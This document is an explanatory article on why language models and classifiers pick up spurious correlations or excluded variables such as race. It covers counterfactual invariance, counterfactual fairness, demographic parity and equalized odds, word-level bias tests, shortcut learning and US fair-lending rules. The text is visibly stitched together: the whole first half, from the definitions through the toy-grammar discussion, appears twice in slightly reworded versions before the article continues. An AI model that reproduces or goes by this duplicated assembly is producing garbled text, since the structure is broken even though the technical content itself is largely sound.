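# Making language models ignore spurious or socially excluded correlations

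## What makes a correlation spurious, and what makes a variable excluded?

A language model is a program that takes text as input and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next in a vast collection of text. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a much smaller set of examples of the behavior they want, such as questions with good answers. In preference training, people compare responses to the same prompt, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind that people prefer. They often use a reward model, a separate model trained on those comparisons to score responses.

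Language models predict better when they learn which things tend to occur together in their training data, whatever the reason for the link. Most of these correlations are harmless or useful, but some are spurious, meaning that they have no causal basis and fail when conditions change. Other variables may predict well but are excluded by law, ethics or the purpose of the task, as American law excludes race as a basis for lending. Researchers have tried to make models ignore both kinds of correlation, with methods that range from deleting the variable to changing the training objective. The choice of method depends largely on which kind is involved.

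The research takes its terms from classification, where a model sorts inputs into categories. A feature is any property of the input that a model could use, such as a word, the length of an essay or a writer's dialect. The label is the answer paired with the input in the training data, such as "positive" for a glowing film review. In pretraining, the label is the next token. The training distribution is the source of the training examples, including its chance patterns. If reviewers on one restaurant site happen to love pizza, that pattern is part of the training distribution, and a model may apply it to a site where reviewers don't.

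### Unreliable links and forbidden ones

In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, in which two quantities move together by chance or because a third drives both. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives an example that shows why this definition does not quite suit machine learning. The range of the tides correlates with the brightness of the night because the phase of the moon governs both. Changing the tides would not brighten the night, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense. But it is stable, so a model that predicted tides from moonlight would do reasonably well.

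Machine-learning researchers usually call a correlation spurious when it can fail to hold in new data. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts features as spurious because their links to the labels tend to change when real-world data shift. The standard example is an image classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by the background, because photos mostly show cows on grass and camels in deserts. It then mistakes a cow on sand for a camel. For language models, a suitable definition of a spurious correlation is an association between a feature and a label that does not reflect the causal relation of interest and can change between settings. A stable feature keeps the same relation to the label across all the settings that matter.

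*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes how such associations get into text. One way is confounding, where an unobserved common cause affects both variables. People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothing, and book reviews may also get more "helpful" votes, so cheerful wording is associated with helpfulness. Selection can also create these associations. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, then horror films in the dataset will tend to have high ratings. Such links weaken or disappear if the product mix or the cut-off changes.

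An excluded variable is one that law, ethics or the owner of a task rules out as a basis for an output, whether or not it is predictive. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating by race, color, sex, age or national origin, among other factors, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. The ban does not depend on whether these attributes help predict default. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a loan case in which a protected attribute does affect default. Prejudiced employers turn away qualified applicants from one group, and employment affects whether people default, so group membership is a cause of default. A lender who uses group membership predicts default more accurately but also carries the employers' prejudice into lending decisions.

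Removing a spurious feature from a model may lower its accuracy on data like the training data, but should improve accuracy when conditions change. Removing an excluded variable can lower accuracy everywhere, and whoever excludes it has to accept that loss. Accuracy under new conditions is therefore a fair test of whether an image classifier has stopped relying on grassy backgrounds, but a poor test of whether a lender has stopped using race.

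### Three cases

Whether an essay grader should reward punctuation habits depends on the exam. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) covers a national exam that scores punctuation as its own category, alongside vocabulary and syntax. The punctuation score correlated most strongly with how often a text needed missing punctuation marks added, as it should.

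Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, built a grader for a situational judgment test. In one scenario, two friends clash over how to run a group project, and students write how the pair could have worked better with the group. The scores should reflect skills such as collaboration, and the grader's designers treat spelling, grammar and structure as irrelevant. Walsh and Ivan put random character errors into 545 responses and scored them again. With 30% of characters altered, the average score on a scale of 1 to 5 fell from 3.11 to 2.98. At 40%, where the text is close to gibberish, it fell to 2.24. The makers tested only their own system, but the result shows that a grader can be largely unaffected by surface errors, which would be a defect if it were grading a language exam.

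A spurious correlation can also involve an excluded variable. Suppose a grader for the judgment test learned from human marks that students who punctuate carefully tend to give thoughtful answers. That correlation would be spurious, and it would fail for thoughtful students writing in a second language. Punctuation would also be an excluded variable, because the test's owner has ruled it out.

The lender's case is harder. A borrower's postcode may predict default for decades, through local wages and jobs. Where people of different races live in different places, the postcode is also a proxy for race, meaning a permitted feature that carries information about an excluded variable. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) gives zip code, the American postcode, as an example. How far a lender may use it depends on the law, which has just changed in the United States.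 In April 2026 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalized a rule that drops "disparate impact" under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) defines disparate-impact liability as liability for lending policies that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. It is a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the groups that sued over the rule in October.

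Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to concentrate on disparate treatment and proxy discrimination, but warns that they can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. Using the same postcode, with the same correlation behind it, can therefore be a modest legal risk in one loan and a serious one in another. The April 2026 change to Regulation B altered that risk without any change in borrowers.

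In the third case, someone asks a language model which painkiller to take and mentions that she is pregnant. Doctors advise against ibuprofen in later pregnancy, so the right answer depends on her pregnancy, for a biological reason that holds in every setting. Pregnancy is neither spurious nor excluded here, and a model that ignored it would be dangerous. In a job application, the same fact is an excluded variable. Whether a model should ignore a variable therefore depends on the task, though when differences between groups should count is a separate question.

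### What ignoring a variable could mean

Even with the variable settled, "ignore it" has several exact meanings, and a model can satisfy one while failing another.

The most direct is counterfactual invariance. Let Z be the variable that should not matter, X the input text and f the model. Veitch and colleagues write X(z) for the text as it would have been had Z taken the value z, with all else fixed. The model is counterfactually invariant to Z if

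f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′,

apart from inputs that have probability zero. In words, the output would be the same had the variable taken another value. If Z is the cuisine in a restaurant review, then changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" should leave the predicted sentiment alone. Two such inputs, which differ only in the variable under test and in whatever wording must change with it, form a counterfactual pair.

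The condition covers more than the swapped word, because X(z) includes everything in the text that Z would have altered. If the writer of a résumé had been a man instead of a woman, the name would differ, and perhaps the school and the hobbies too. Researchers can observe only one version of each real document, so they have to construct the other or find indirect signs of it.

Counterfactual fairness is the same requirement where the variable is a protected attribute such as race or sex. Kusner and colleagues state it for a prediction Ŷ about a person with protected attribute A, other observed attributes X and unobserved background factors U:

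P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a),

for every outcome y and every value a′ that A could take. The calculation has three steps. From what is known about the person, infer the probable background factors U. Then replace the actual value of A with another. Finally, recompute everything that A influences, including the other attributes and the prediction. The distribution of the prediction must not move.

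Their example of a car insurer shows why the recomputing matters. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race also buy red cars more often, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by color charges members of that race more on average, even though it never uses race, because color acts as a proxy for it. In the counterfactual calculation, changing a person's race changes the probable color of their car and therefore the price, so the insurer fails the test.

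All this requires a causal model of who buys red cars and why. *Counterfactual Fairness* takes both the causal model and the list of protected attributes as given. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that someone must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the actual world. This choice hardly matters when swapping an adjective in a restaurant review, but it is most of the problem when asking what an applicant's life would have been like as a member of another race.

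Two further conditions avoid counterfactuals and compare groups. Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of group membership. In the notation of *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), with h for the classifier,

P[h(X) = ŷ | A = a] = P[h(X) = ŷ] for all a and ŷ.

Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, requires the same independence only among cases with the same true label Y:

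P[h(X) = ŷ | A = a, Y = y] = P[h(X) = ŷ | Y = y] for all a, y and ŷ.

A small invented example separates them. Of 100 applicants in one group 80 would repay a loan, and of 100 in another group 60 would. A lender with perfect foresight approves exactly those 140 people. This meets equalized odds, because everyone who would repay gets a loan and everyone who would default is refused, whatever their group. It breaks demographic parity, with approval rates of 80% and 60%. It even breaks the looser "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which each group's selection rate must reach at least 80% of the highest group's rate, since 60 is only 75% of 80. To approve 70 from each group, the lender would have to refuse ten people who would repay and lend to ten who would default. And if the gap in repayment comes from prejudiced employers, the lender with perfect foresight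 fails counterfactual fairness as well. (Which of the group conditions follows from counterfactual fairness depends on the causal structure of the data, as Veitch and colleagues prove.)

Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to estimate how the choice among these conditions affects a lender's profit. They modeled a lender who profits on any group of borrowers of whom more than 82% do not default. A single cut-off for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equalized odds kept 80.2%, and demographic parity kept 69.8%. Under the single cut-off, though, black people who would not have defaulted had a markedly harder time qualifying than others. Hardt and colleagues add that where other features already encode race, a race-blind rule is equivalent to maximizing profit.

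### Can the data show that a correlation is spurious?

In the cases so far, somebody knew in advance which correlations were bad. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposes a statistic for finding them, based on the strong claim that in a language-understanding task, every correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious. With two labels, this means that p(y | xᵢ) should equal 0.5 for each feature xᵢ, where a feature is typically the presence of a word.

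They argue that meaning lies in how words combine. "Amazing" appears mostly in favorable film reviews, but it can also be negated or used sarcastically, so a competent reader does not judge a review by that word alone. A model that does so has learned about reviewers' habits rather than about language.

The claim yields a test. For a word that occurs n times, compare the share p̂ of those occurrences that carry a given label with the share p₀ expected by chance:

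z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

Gardner and colleagues ran this test on SNLI, a dataset in which the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A very large number of the 28,000 words in the vocabulary failed, including ordinary words such as "for" and "to". Collecting more data in the same way does not remove the bias and only makes it easier to detect. In a task with two labels, if annotators throw out, with probability r, any example that pairs a certain word with one label, the probability of the other label given that word approaches 1/(2 − r) instead of the 1/2 it should be. If r is 1/2, it approaches 2/3.

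Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies with a toy grammar. Every sentence has a food, a linking verb and a verdict, as in "the pizza / turned out to be / crispy and delicious", and only the verb and the verdict determine the sentiment. The grammar produces praise of pizza and complaints about sushi with probability (1 + α)/4 each, and complaints about pizza and praise of sushi with probability (1 − α)/4 each. When α is 0.6, 80% of the pizza sentences are positive, so "pizza" predicts the label well. But swapping "pizza" for "sushi" never changes a sentence's sentiment, so the correlation is spurious in the classical sense that the label does not causally depend on the food.

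Conversely, a label can depend causally on words that do not correlate with it. Suppose the grammar uses negation half the time, equally in praise and complaint. The positive sentences are then "is delicious" and "isn't disappointing", and the negative ones are "is disappointing" and "isn't delicious", with all four equally common. Each word appears as often with one label as with the other, so every word passes Gardner's test, but deleting the "n't" still flips the sentiment.

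Eisenstein's further point is probably a stronger objection to the test than the two counterexamples. Perfect balance of this kind requires every such probability in the grammar to take exactly the right value, and the number of conditions grows with the size of the grammar. In real text, nearly every word will therefore correlate with nearly every label. A test that flags all these correlations cannot identify the ones that threaten a model's reliability. Identifying those requires knowledge of the domain, for instance that the sentiment of a film review should not depend on which actors it names.

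## What makes a correlation spurious, and what makes a variable excluded?

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next in a vast collection of text. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a much smaller set of examples of the behavior they want, such as questions with good answers. In preference training, people compare responses to the same prompt, and developers shift the model toward the kind people prefer. Developers often do this with a reward model, a separate model that learns from those comparisons to score responses.

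A language model predicts better when it learns which things tend to occur together in its training data, whatever the reason for the correlation. Most such correlations are harmless or useful, but some are spurious, meaning that they have no causal basis and fail when conditions change. Others may predict well but are excluded by law, ethics or the purpose of the task, as American law excludes race as a basis for lending. Researchers have tried to make models ignore both kinds, using methods that range from deleting the variable to rewriting the training objective. The appropriate method depends a good deal on the kind of correlation.

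The research takes its vocabulary from classification, where a model sorts inputs into categories. A feature is any property of the input that a model could use, such as a word, the length of an essay, or a writer's dialect. The label is the answer paired with the input in the training data, such as "positive" for a glowing film review. In pretraining, the next token serves as the label. The training distribution is the source of the training examples, and it includes accidental patterns in how often things occur. If reviewers on one restaurant site happen to love pizza, a model trained on their reviews may carry that pattern over to a site where reviewers don't.

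### Unreliable links and forbidden ones

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, meaning that two quantities move together by chance or because a third thing drives both. An example in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) shows why this definition doesn't quite suit machine learning. The range of the tides correlates with the brightness of the night because the phase of the moon governs both. Changing the tides would not brighten the night, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense. But it is also stable, so a model that predicted tides from moonlight would do reasonably well.

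Machine-learning researchers usually call a correlation spurious if it can fail when the data change. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts features as spurious because their links to the labels tend to change when real-world data shift. The standard example is an image classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by the background, because most photos show cows on grass and camels in deserts. It then mistakes a cow on sand for a camel. For language models, a suitable definition of a spurious correlation is an association between a feature and a label that does not reflect the causal relation of interest and can change between settings. A stable feature keeps the same relation to the label across all the settings that matter.

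*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes how such associations get into text. One cause is confounding, where an unobserved common cause affects both variables. For example, book buyers may write more cheerful reviews than clothing buyers do, and book reviews may also get more "helpful" votes, so cheerful wording becomes correlated with helpfulness. Selecting which examples enter a dataset can also create a correlation. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do. Horror is then correlated with high ratings within that dataset. These links weaken or disappear when the product mix or the cut-off changes.

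An excluded variable is one that law, ethics or the owner of a task rules out as a basis for an output, whether or not it helps predict the outcome. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating by race, color, sex, age or national origin, among other factors, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. That ban does not depend on these attributes being uninformative. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a loan case in which prejudiced employers turn away qualified applicants from one group. Having a job affects whether people default, so group membership is a cause of default. A lender who uses group membership therefore predicts default more accurately, but also passes on the employers' prejudice.

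Removing a spurious feature from a model may reduce accuracy on data like the training data, but it should improve accuracy when conditions change. Removing an excluded variable can reduce accuracy everywhere, and whoever excludes it has to accept that loss. Accuracy under new conditions is therefore a fair test of whether an image classifier has stopped relying on grassy backgrounds, but a poor test of whether a lender has stopped using race.

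### Three cases

Whether an essay grader is wrong to reward punctuation habits depends on the exam. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) studies a national exam that scores punctuation as its own category, alongside vocabulary and syntax. The punctuation score correlated most strongly with how often a text lacked necessary punctuation marks, which is appropriate for a score meant to measure punctuation.

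Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, built a grader for a situational judgment test. Students read, for example, about two friends who clash over how to run a group project, and then write how the pair could have worked better with the group. The scores should reflect skills such as collaboration, and the designers count spelling, grammar and structure as irrelevant. Walsh and Ivan put random character errors into 545 responses and scored them again. With 30% of characters altered, the average score on a scale of 1 to 5 fell from 3.11 to 2.98. At 40%, where the text is close to gibberish, it fell to 2.24. This is one system tested by its own makers, but it shows that surface errors can have little effect on a grader's scores, which would be a defect in a language exam.

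The two categories can overlap. Suppose a grader for the judgment test had learned from human marks that students who punctuate carefully tend to give thoughtful answers. That correlation would be spurious, and it would fail for thoughtful students writing in a second language. Punctuation would also be an excluded variable, because the test's owner has ruled it out.

The lender's case is harder. A borrower's postcode may predict default for decades, through local wages and jobs. Where people of different races live in different places, the postcode is also a proxy for race, meaning a permitted feature that carries information about an excluded variable. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) gives zip code as an example of a proxy.

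The law determines how far a lender may use a postcode. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, finalized a rule in April 2026 that drops "disparate impact" under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). Disparate-impact liability covers lending policies that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the groups that sued over the rule in October. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to focus on disparate treatment and proxy discrimination, and warns that disparate-impact liability remains under the Fair Housing Act and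 many state laws. The legal risk of using the same postcode can therefore be modest for one loan and serious for another, and can change with a new rule, even when the correlation behind it stays the same.

In the third case, someone asks a language model which painkiller to take and mentions that she is pregnant. Doctors advise against ibuprofen in later pregnancy, so the right answer depends on the pregnancy, for a biological reason that holds in every setting. Pregnancy is neither spurious nor excluded here, and a model that ignored it would be dangerous. In a job application, the same fact is an excluded variable. Whether a model should ignore a variable therefore depends on the task, though when differences between groups should count is a separate question.

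### What ignoring a variable could mean

Even with the variable settled, "ignore it" has several exact meanings, and a model can satisfy one while failing another.

The most direct is counterfactual invariance. Let Z be the variable that should not matter, X the input text and f the model. Veitch and colleagues write X(z) for the text as it would have been had Z taken the value z, with all else fixed. The model is counterfactually invariant to Z if

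f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′,

apart from inputs that have probability zero. In words, the output would be the same had the variable taken another value. If Z is the cuisine in a restaurant review, then changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" should leave the predicted sentiment alone. Two such inputs, which differ only in the variable under test and in whatever wording must change with it, form a counterfactual pair.

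The condition covers more than the swapped word, though, because X(z) includes everything in the text that Z would have altered. If the writer of a résumé had been a man instead of a woman, the name would differ, and perhaps the school and the hobbies too. Only one version of each real document exists, so researchers have to construct the other or find indirect signs of it.

Counterfactual fairness is the same requirement where the variable is a protected attribute such as race or sex. Kusner and colleagues state it for a prediction Ŷ about a person with protected attribute A, other observed attributes X and unobserved background factors U:

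P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a),

for every outcome y and every value a′ that A could take. The calculation has three steps. From the observed facts about the person, infer the probable background factors U. Then replace the actual value of A with another. Finally, recompute everything that A influences, including the other attributes and the prediction. The distribution of the prediction must not move.

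Their example of a car insurer shows why the recomputing matters. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race also buy red cars more often, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by color never uses race, yet it charges that race more because color acts as a proxy. In the counterfactual calculation, changing a person's race changes the probable color of their car, and therefore the price, so the insurer fails the test.

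All this depends on a causal model of who buys red cars and why, which Kusner and colleagues assume is available. They also take the list of protected attributes as given. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the actual world. This choice hardly matters when swapping an adjective in a restaurant review, but it is most of the difficulty in working out what an applicant's life would have been like as a member of another race.

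Two further conditions avoid counterfactuals and compare groups. Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of group membership. In the notation of *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), with h for the classifier,

P[h(X) = ŷ | A = a] = P[h(X) = ŷ] for all a and ŷ.

Equalized odds comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It requires the same independence only among cases with the same true label Y:

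P[h(X) = ŷ | A = a, Y = y] = P[h(X) = ŷ | Y = y] for all a, y and ŷ.

A small invented example separates them. Of 100 applicants in one group 80 would repay a loan, and of 100 in another group 60 would. A lender with perfect foresight approves exactly those 140 people. This meets equalized odds, because in both groups everyone who would repay gets a loan and nobody who would default does. It breaks demographic parity, with approval rates of 80% and 60%. It even breaks the looser "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which each group's selection rate must reach at least 80% of the highest group's rate, since 60 is only 75% of 80. To approve 70 from each group, the lender would have to refuse ten people who would repay and lend to ten who would default. And if the gap in repayment comes from prejudiced employers, the lender with perfect foresight fails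 counterfactual fairness as well. (Which of the group conditions follows from counterfactual fairness depends on the causal structure of the data, as Veitch and colleagues prove.)

Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to estimate how the choice among these conditions affects a lender's profit. They modeled a lender who makes money on borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, and calculated how much of the maximum profit the lender would keep under each rule. A single cut-off for all races kept 99.3%, equalized odds 80.2%, and demographic parity 69.8%. But under the single cut-off, black people who would not have defaulted had a markedly harder time qualifying than others. Hardt and colleagues add that where other features already encode race, a race-blind rule is equivalent to maximizing profit.

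### Can the data show that a correlation is spurious?

In the cases so far, someone knew in advance which correlations were bad. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) offers a statistic for finding them, based on the bold claim that every correlation between a single feature and the label in a language-understanding task is spurious. With two labels, this means that p(y | xᵢ) should equal 0.5 for each feature xᵢ, where a feature is typically the presence of a word.

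They argue that meaning lies in how words combine. "Amazing" appears mostly in favorable film reviews, but it can also be negated or used sarcastically, so a competent reader does not judge a review by that word alone. A model that does has learned reviewers' habits rather than the language.

The claim yields a test. For a word that occurs n times, compare the share p̂ of those occurrences that carry a given label with the share p₀ expected by chance:

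z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

Gardner and colleagues ran this test on SNLI, a dataset in which the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A very large number of the 28,000 words in the vocabulary failed, including "for" and "to". Collecting more data in the same way does not remove the bias and only makes it easier to detect. If there are two labels and annotators discard, with probability r, any example that pairs a certain word with one of them, the probability of the other label given that word approaches 1/(2 − r) instead of 1/2. When r is 1/2, for example, it approaches 2/3.

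Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies with a toy grammar. Every sentence has three parts: a food, a linking verb and a verdict, as in "the pizza / turned out to be / crispy and delicious". By construction, only the verb and the verdict determine the sentiment. The grammar produces praise of pizza and complaints about sushi with probability (1 + α)/4 each, and complaints about pizza and praise of sushi with probability (1 − α)/4 each. When α is 0.6, 80% of the pizza sentences are positive, so "pizza" predicts the label, but swapping "pizza" for "sushi" in a sentence doesn't change its sentiment. This is the classical case of a spurious correlation, in which the label correlates with a feature but isn't causally sensitive to it.

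A label can also depend causally on words that have no correlation with it. If the grammar uses negation half the time, equally in praise and complaint, positive sentences end in "is delicious" or "isn't disappointing" and negative ones in "is disappointing" or "isn't delicious", with all four endings equally common. Each of these words appears equally often with both labels, so all of them pass Gardner's test, but deleting the "n't" flips the sentiment.

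Such perfect balance is a rare coincidence, which may be the more serious objection. It requires several probabilities in the grammar to take exactly the right values, and Eisenstein notes that the number of such conditions grows with the size of the grammar. In real text, almost any word will correlate with the label to some degree, so a test that flags every such word cannot identify the ones that threaten a model's reliability. Identifying those requires knowledge of the domain, for instance that the sentiment of a film review should not depend on which actors it names.

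The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Gardner and colleagues concede that relying on the word "amazing" is useful if the goal is only to classify film reviews accurately. The same correlation in the same data becomes a red herring when the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. Their criterion makes sense for writing test questions for models, but Eisenstein's seems clearly better for deciding what a working model should ignore.

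A better statistic would not remove the need for judgment. Hardt and colleagues construct two imaginary worlds. In the first, default correlates with race A, and another feature X₂, say a person's financial record, relates to race only through default. The best score is A + X₂, which amounts to profiling by race. In the second, default depends only on wealth X₃, which correlates with race, and the best score is X₃. With suitable numbers, the joint distribution of outcome, race and score is identical in the two worlds, so no test on those three quantities can tell racial profiling from an assessment of wealth. Access to the features adds little for anyone who does not know what they mean, since a feature like the lender's postcode could belong to either world.

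In practice, researchers call a correlation spurious depending on what they want the model to do. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers and recorded why each treated a correlation as spurious. In 44% of the papers, a reason was that the correlation failed on new data, in 36% that it was irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it was harmful, and in 18% that it didn't match human judgment. Some papers gave several reasons. Only 4% relied on a causal definition.

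Calling all of these correlations spurious can mislead. Minority groups are frequent targets of online abuse, so mentions of them correlate with toxicity, and Bell and Wang describe that correlation as true and stable. A filter that relies on it flags harmless posts that contain "gay" or "lesbian", so whoever runs the filter has good reason to exclude group mentions as a variable. But an engineer who checked whether the correlation was spurious, in the sense of breaking on new data, would find that it holds.

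## Why do models trained to predict rely on correlations with no causal basis?

Training lowers a model's error on its training examples. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer, averaged over the examples. Gradient descent repeatedly changes each parameter slightly in whichever direction lowers that average. This procedure doesn't distinguish correlations that have a causal basis from those that don't. If reviews that mention pizza tend to be positive on one restaurant site, the model can lower its error by using the word "pizza" to predict a positive review, just as it can with "delicious".

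A shortcut is a feature that a model relies on because it is easy to learn and predictive in training, though its link to the label is unstable. Some shortcuts carry information about the label that the stable features lack, so even a perfectly trained model would use them. Preventing this requires changing the data or the objective. Other shortcuts add no information because a stable feature already determines the label. Models often rely on them anyway, but a better training procedure can help.

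### When the shortcut adds information

Suppose a model can use two features to classify restaurant reviews as favorable or unfavorable, and the two classes are equally common. The reviewer's choice of adjectives, a stable feature, matches the label 80% of the time. Whether the review mentions pizza, a shortcut, matches the label 90% of the time. The two features are independent given the label.

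The best predictor adds up the evidence as log-odds. The adjectives contribute log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and the pizza contributes log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, each toward the label it indicates. When the two agree, the total is about 3.6, which gives that label a probability of 97%. When they disagree, the pizza's contribution is larger by 0.81, which gives its label a probability of 69%. The predictor therefore follows the pizza shortcut whenever the two conflict, and it is right 90% of the time overall.

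Now move the model to a site whose reviewers dislike pizza, so that the shortcut matches the label only 10% of the time.

| Which features match the label | Share of reviews in training | Share on the new site | Is the model right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 72% | 8% | Yes |
| Pizza only | 18% | 2% | Yes |
| Adjectives only | 8% | 72% | No |
| Neither | 2% | 18% | No |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 10%, and in 18% of the reviews the model assigns the wrong answer a probability of 97%. A model that used only the adjectives would still be right 80% of the time.

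On the original site, the average cross-entropy is 0.72 bits with the adjectives alone, 0.47 with pizza alone and 0.36 with both, so the model with the lowest error uses both and gives pizza the larger weight. Training worked correctly in producing this model, and a better optimizer would only find it sooner.

More data from the same site need not help either, and it can hurt. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The part of the cost that depends on the choice of model p is

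L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of examples and D(p) is the average number of bits wasted per example by using p in place of the true probabilities. With few examples the first term dominates and a simple model wins. As N grows, accuracy matters more and complexity less. In the pizza example, adding the shortcut to the adjectives saves 0.36 bits per review. If the shortcut took 1,000 extra bits to describe, it would pay for itself after about 2,800 reviews, and a smaller dataset would have kept the model on the adjectives.

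The same formula also applies when the shortcut is simple and the stable feature is complicated but more predictive. In that case, more data moves the model from the shortcut to the stable feature. Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to say whether the digit was above or below 5. The digit's color was a simple, unreliable cue. A watermark was a complicated one, since a network had to memorize a bank of patterns to exploit it. As the training set grew, the networks moved between features in the order the theory predicts. Networks can therefore favor the stable feature within an intermediate range of dataset sizes, simple shortcuts below that range, and complicated shortcuts above it.

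Many excluded variables are of this kind, such as group membership in the loan case with prejudiced employers. A model trained only to predict default is likely to use group membership, or a proxy for it, and to use it more fully as the data grow.

### When the stable feature is enough

In other tasks, the shortcut adds no information. Whether a photo shows someone with blond hair depends on the hair, so knowing the person's sex doesn't help a model that can see the hair. The model could drive its error toward zero using only the hair, which is the stable feature. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ask why ordinary training still produces models that depend on the shortcut.

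In their main experiment, each example has 300 numbers and a label of +1 or −1. One number always equals the label, so it is a perfect stable feature. Another, the shortcut, is ten times as large and has the same sign as the label in 90% of training examples. The other 298 are random noise. They trained a linear model, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, on 1,000 examples. Then they tested it on 1,000 more in which the shortcut matched the label's sign only 10% of the time. The model classified every training example correctly, with a final error of around one billionth. Even after 50,000 passes through the training set, it was right on less than 40% of the test data, which is worse than chance.

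A model's margin on an example is its score multiplied by the label. A positive margin means a correct answer, and a larger one means a more confident answer. The cross-entropy loss on an example with margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)). This shrinks as m grows but never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the margins long after every answer is right. Earlier mathematical work showed that when a linear model can separate the two labels, its weights come to point in the same direction as the max-margin solution, which is the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

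The size of the weight each feature needs to increase the margin is then what matters. To add 1 to the margin, the stable feature needs a weight of 1, while the shortcut, being ten times as large, needs only 0.1. The shortcut's squared weight is therefore a hundredth of the stable feature's. But the shortcut lowers the margin on the 100 or so exceptions, the examples where it points the wrong way.

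The model can use the noise to classify the exceptions correctly. Each example has 298 random noise values, which together nearly identify it. The model can set its noise weights to a scaled sum of the exceptions' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. On an exception, the example's own noise vector then adds to the margin an amount proportional to the number of noise values. On any other example, the contributions are random and largely cancel, so they grow only with the square root of that number. Given enough noise values, the model can memorize the exceptions with little effect on its predictions for other examples.

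Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution will, with high probability, rely more on the shortcut than on the stable feature if exceptions to the shortcut make up less than a tenth of the data, there are enough noise values, and the shortcut is large enough. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than there are training examples, where people don't usually worry about memorization. The model can use noise to memorize the exceptions in the training set, but this doesn't help it on new data. In the experiment, it classified about 90% of new examples correctly when the shortcut pointed the right way, and about 30% when it didn't. The result depends on the noise. Other researchers who analyzed a similar task without noise had concluded that gradient descent would learn only the stable feature.

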